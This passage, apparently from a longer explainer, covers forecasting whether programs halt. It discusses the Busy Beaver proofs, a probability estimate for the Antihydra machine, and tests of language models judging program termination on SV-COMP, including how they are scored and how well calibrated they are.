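Christiano and colleagues reply that an estimate can be reasonable given the arguments presented, provided nobody selected them to mislead. To deal with selected arguments, a reasoner would also need beliefs about how they were chosen, which a heuristic estimator does not have. They think the endless swings affect only badly behaved quantities like these sums, not ordinary ones such as the number of twin primes below a million. But they have no proof of this, and they accept that their goal would be impossible if selective arguments could make the estimate of any quantity swing endlessly.

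## Forecasts for particular programs in the 2020s

The random-walk argument about Antihydra gives a probability that the program halts. Antihydra came out of the search for Busy Beaver values, in which researchers have to determine whether each machine of a given size halts. They have done this for all machines with up to five states. No one has yet determined whether some six-state machines halt, and for several of these researchers can only offer a forecast.

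### Five states

In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state Turing machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. To prove that this is the record, someone had to show that every five-state machine still running at that point runs forever. Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted in 1990 that nobody ever would. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof, which an online group called bbchallenge completed in 2024. Most of the group's contributors have no academic affiliation, and some are anonymous.

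There are about 16.7 trillion ways to fill in a five-state machine's table of instructions, but many of the resulting machines differ only in the names of their states or in instructions they never use. The proof starts from an empty table and adds an instruction only when the machine needs it, which leaves 181,385,789 machines. It then applies *deciders*, algorithms that each recognise certain kinds of behaviour. A machine's configuration is the contents of its tape together with its state and position. Nearly all the deciders look for a set of configurations that contains the starting one but no halting one, and that the machine can't leave. If such a set exists, the machine runs forever.

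Every decider failed on thirteen machines, which needed proofs of their own. One of them, Skelet #1, settles into a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ apparently chaotic steps, too many for a computer to find the loop by running the machine one step at a time. The proof checker Coq verifies the whole argument in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), the project's monthly newsletter, Marcelo Fornet used the language model Claude in July 2026 to translate almost all of the proof into Lean, another proof checker, and the rest followed within two weeks.

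With six states, the same method of listing machines gives about 33 billion. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* counts 608 that were still undecided on 30 October 2026, treating equivalent machines as one. Waiting for them to halt is hopeless as a general method, since one six-state machine that does halt takes more steps than a tower of exponents made of 2s whose height is the value of another tower of 65,536 2s.

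### The Antihydra calculation

A contributor who writes as mxdys reported Antihydra's erratic behaviour in June 2024, and another, Racheline, soon found the simple rule behind it. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* gives the rule and a proof that the machine follows it. Start with the number h = 8 and a counter at 0, and repeat these steps:

1. If h is even, add 2 to the counter. If h is odd, subtract 1.
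2. If the counter is now −1, halt.
3. Multiply h by 3/2 and round down.

The number h runs through 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90 and 135, which takes the counter to 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 10. Each pass through the rule takes the machine many steps, 47 for the first pass and 2,713 for the sixth. The machine halts if h has ever taken more than twice as many odd values as even ones. The rule resembles the one in the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem in which one halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds 1.

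To forecast whether the counter ever reaches −1, we can treat the parity of each h as the toss of a fair coin. Let r be the probability that the counter ever falls to one below its present value. With probability 1/2 the next number is odd and this happens at once. Otherwise the counter rises by 2 and has to fall by three. It can only fall one level at a time, and each fall again has probability r, so

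r = 1/2 + r³/2.

This is the same as (r − 1)(r² + r − 1) = 0, and the solutions between 0 and 1 are r = 1 and r = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. The first would mean that the counter is certain to fall below any level it reaches. But it gains half a point per toss on average, so in the long run it rises, and r must be 0.618. From a counter of b, it has to fall b + 1 levels to reach −1, so

P(halts, from a counter of b) = 0.618^(b+1).

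The estimate therefore depends only on the present value of the counter, and we can update it by running the rule:

| Passes through the rule | Counter | Estimated probability of halting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.618 |
| 7 | 11 | 0.003 |
| about 200, if the parities behave like tosses | 100 | about 10⁻²¹ |
| 2³⁸ (about 275 billion) | more than 2³⁷ | below 2.884 × 10^(−28,723,042,565) |

The last row is BusyBeaverWiki's latest figure. In 2025, Blanchard and colleagues gave a probability of 4.84 × 10^(−224,394,395), when the counter in the longest run they cited was a little over a billion.

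Each estimate is also the average of the two that can follow it. When the counter is at 11, the probability is 0.31%, and it rises to 0.50% if the next number is odd or falls to 0.12% if the next number is even. Under the coin assumption, the forecaster's next revision therefore averages zero, which is what Christiano, Hilton and colleagues ask of a heuristic estimator.

### What the coin assumption leaves unproven

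The coin assumption is exactly right for a starting number picked at random. The first n parities depend only on the remainder when the starting number is divided by 2ⁿ, and each of the 2ⁿ possible patterns of odd and even comes from exactly one remainder. For example, among the starting numbers 0 to 15, the eight odd numbers halt at the first pass, and 6 halts at the fourth because it leads to the odd numbers 9, 13 and 19. The other seven survive all four passes. So 9 of the 16 halt, the same proportion that four tosses of a coin would give.

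But Antihydra always starts from 8. Since 8 is 2 × 2 × 2, and each pass replaces one factor of 2 with a 3, the first three numbers are even. Accounting for this puts the counter at 6 and lowers the estimate from 61.8% to 0.618⁷, or 3.4%. As with the twin primes, one presumes independence until one finds a connection. The first connection here is easy to find, but there may be others further on.

Nobody has proved that the values of h are even half the time, or the weaker claim that odd values stay below two thirds of the total, which would be enough to keep the machine running. BusyBeaverWiki relates this difficulty to Kurt Mahler's older, long-unsolved problem about the fractional parts of multiples of powers of 3/2. By an argument of Odlyzko and Wilf, there is a constant K such that the nth value of h is K × (3/2)ⁿ, rounded down, plus 1, so its parity depends on such fractional parts.

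A proof that half the numbers are even in the long run would still not quite settle whether the program halts. It would show that the counter eventually stays above zero, so a halt could occur only in some finite initial stretch of the run. Unless the proof also gave a rate of convergence, nobody would know how much of the run to check.

The published figure is therefore the probability that Antihydra halts if the parities behave like coin tosses, and should not be read as anybody's reasonable degree of belief that it halts. If a mathematician thinks there is one chance in a billion that some hidden regularity brings the counter down, that chance far exceeds the calculated risk, and further simulation on the same assumption will not tell her how likely such a regularity is. Blanchard and colleagues warn that bad probabilistic models can give a 100% chance of halting to machines that people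 have proved never halt. Still, the long run is some evidence for the coin-toss assumption. After 2³⁸ fair tosses the counter would average 2³⁷, and the actual counter has passed that value.

### Other open machines

The bbchallenge group calls such machines *Cryptids*, meaning roughly that a short mathematical rule describes the machine but whether it halts looks very hard to determine. Contributors use the mathematician John Conway's word *probviously* for conclusions that a probability argument makes seem obvious. Several six-state Cryptids probviously never halt, and several others probviously do. One machine has an estimated 3/5 chance of settling into a repeating pattern and a 2/5 chance of halting.

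A machine with three states and three symbols has an estimated 100% chance of halting, and would set a new record for its size if it did. Nobody has been able to run it long enough to see it halt. Simulating it step by step may take longer than any computer can run, so confirming the forecast would require a faster way to simulate it or a proof that it halts.

Some open machines have simple rules but no known link to a problem that mathematicians already consider hard. One of them computes a pair of numbers (a, b), starting from (1, 2). If a is at least b, the next pair is (a − b, 4b + 2), and otherwise it is (2a + 1, b − a). The machine halts if the two numbers are ever equal. The run begins (1, 2), (3, 1), (2, 6), (5, 4), (1, 18). Blanchard and colleagues report that a probability argument again favours running forever. In August 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), contributors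 were debating whether to call this machine a Cryptid, since no such link was known.

Antihydra is judged to be difficult, but no one has shown that its halting is independent of Peano arithmetic (PA). *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) calls it speculative whether any six-state Cryptid comes close to the limits of what is provable. Larger machines do reach those limits. Since the 748-state result, others have presented machines with 636 and then 432 states whose behaviour the usual set theory cannot settle, although the 432-state machine still awaited verification in 2025. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), someone claimed in September 2026 to have reached 256 states with the help of the language model GPT-6 Astra, and a formal check was in progress. Aaronson has conjectured that 20 states are enough for a machine whose behaviour set theory cannot settle, and 10 for one that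 PA cannot settle.

### Language models as forecasters

Most programs that people write are longer than these machines but have a recognisable purpose, and an experienced programmer can often tell whether one will stop. Since 2025 researchers have tested whether language models can do the same. *CWM* (2025), a report by Meta's FAIR CodeGen team on its model with 32 billion parameters, includes a preliminary test called HaltEval. The team had trained the model partly on records of running Python programs, including traces of more than 120 million functions, so that it learned to predict how each line changes the variables. In HaltEval, the team tested this model and Alibaba's Qwen3 on simplified Python versions of programs from two collections of termination problems.

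Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, ran a much larger test, published in January 2026. They used all 2,328 C programs from the termination category of SV-COMP 2025, an annual competition for software that checks other software. The model has to decide whether the program stops for every possible input, and may answer "unknown". About 66% of the programs do stop. The scoring is harsh on mistakes:

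| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correctly "stops" | 2 |
| Correctly "may run forever", with a valid witness | 1 |
| "Unknown", or correctly "may run forever" without a valid witness | 0 |
| Wrongly "may run forever" | −16 |
| Wrongly "stops" | −32 |

A *witness* here is a graph of program states that contains a loop the program can enter and never leave. A separate verification tool, UAutomizer, checks the witness.

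Sultan and colleagues asked each model for 20 answers per program. For the competition score below, they drew ten of these at a time and counted the result as "unknown" unless all the definite answers agreed. The F1 scores are for single answers. F1 combines the proportion of a model's verdicts of one kind that are right with the proportion of cases of that kind that it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

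| Model and year of release | Competition score | F1, stops | F1, may run forever | Programs without agreement | Correct "may run forever" verdicts with a valid witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 3,520 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 3% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 3,448 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 8% | 40.7% |
| CWM (2025) | 3,129 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 22% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B (2025) | 2,895 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 23% | 24.8% |
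| GPT-4o (2024) | 546 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 30% | 27.3% |

The first two models would have finished second and third in the competition, behind a specialised tool called PROTON. The comparison is rough, because the tools had 15 minutes of ordinary processor time for each program, while the models ran on different hardware and answered many times. GPT-4o, the only one of the five models that does not reason at length before answering, scores below 0.79 on the first F1 measure, which is what a program would score by always answering "stops".

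### Confidence without probabilities

None of these models gave probabilities, so the test can't measure whether about 70% of the programs rated 70% likely to stop actually do. The scoring does reward a model for not answering when it is unsure. A correct "stops" earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 32, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is more than 32/34, or about 94%. The threshold for "may run forever" is the same if the witness is sure to be valid. If only 41% of witnesses are valid, the threshold rises to 97.5%.

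The two best models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered "unknown" only 0.5% and 0.3% of the time, compared with 6% for CWM and 26% for GPT-4o. Withholding answers on which the ten attempts disagreed improved scores a great deal, especially for the weaker models. Qwen3's score rose from 225 to 2,895 and GPT-4o's from −5,145 to 546. Disagreement between attempts is therefore a useful sign that a model may be wrong. But a model can also make the same mistake ten times, so GPT-5's consistency alone doesn't establish that it is better calibrated, although Sultan and colleagues take it as a sign of that. A proper measure of calibration could treat the share of attempts with the answer "stops" as a probability and compare it with the outcomes.

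### From a verdict to a proof

A correct verdict from a language model does not by itself give the user a way to check it. Even GPT-5 produced a valid witness for only two in five of the programs it correctly classified as ones that may run forever. Its other witnesses were all well-formed graphs, but the checker rejected the loops they described.

Sultan and colleagues also tried a simpler kind of witness, a logical condition on the inputs. For example, "x < 0 and y = 0" means that the program runs forever for exactly those inputs. On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the right condition in 87% of its attempts, compared with 80% for the graphs. On 40 programs whose conditions involve products or squares, the figure was 77%. These results are harder to interpret as proofs than those for the graphs, which a tool can check against the program itself. An automatic solver compared each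 condition with one that a person had written for the same program, so this check works only where somebody already has the answer.

The models also did worse on longer programs, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs that run several threads at once. It hardly ever failed on simple loops, arrays and recursion.

### What the accuracy can show

A model could get every program in a benchmark right even though the halting problem is undecidable. But a language model with fixed settings and a limit on the length of its answer is itself an algorithm, so it must fail on some programs, such as one written to do the opposite of what the model predicts. The benchmark contains no programs of that kind, and its score doesn't measure how often a model would fail on them.

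The SV-COMP set also contains no program like Antihydra. Every program in it has an expected answer, which means that somebody was able to work out what the program does or built it to behave that way. High accuracy on such programs is a reason to trust a model on similar ones, just as a frequency among solved cases supports a forecast for the next case. That accuracy doesn't justify trusting the model on a program that no known method has settled. Language models rival specialised tools on the SV-COMP programs but fall behind them on some decidable puzzles. Sultan and colleagues suggest this is because many of those puzzles are synthetic, whereas the SV-COMP programs are closer to problems that arise naturally.

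The programs and their answers are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Sultan and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this explains the results. Renaming variables and functions made no difference, the models could state conditions in a format that was not available online, scores were lower on longer programs, and GPT-4o did much worse than the models that reason at length. None of this is conclusive. A model might recognise a program by its structure even with its variables renamed, and GPT-4o is older and differs from the other models in many other ways. The test of the new format covered only short programs. Sultan and colleagues leave to later work a stricter check using freshly generated programs and rewritten versions that behave identically.

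The open Busy Beaver machines are a test without this weakness, because no answers existed to leak. In August 2026 mxdys used a language model to produce proofs for 20 undecided six-state machines, and reviewers had confirmed two of the proofs by the time the newsletter reported them. The number of undecided machines fell from 999 at the end of August to 797 at the end of September, and to 608 by the end of October. BusyBeaverWiki attributes the September drop largely to AI solvers. These results are proofs, many of them computer-checkable, so they are stronger evidence than correct guesses. But they can't be used to calculate an accuracy rate, because nobody has published how many machines the models tried and failed to settle.

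*At the Limits of Computability* describes a system, based on Google's Gemini, that does for new machines what Racheline did for Antihydra. It simulates a machine, looks for a short arithmetical rule that summarises many steps, and proves in Lean that the machine follows the rule. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026), the researchers, from Google DeepMind and Cambridge, found new rules for 11 six-state machines that had no documented analysis, and proved similar rules or faster methods of simulation for 15 others. Nobody yet knows whether any of the 11 halts.
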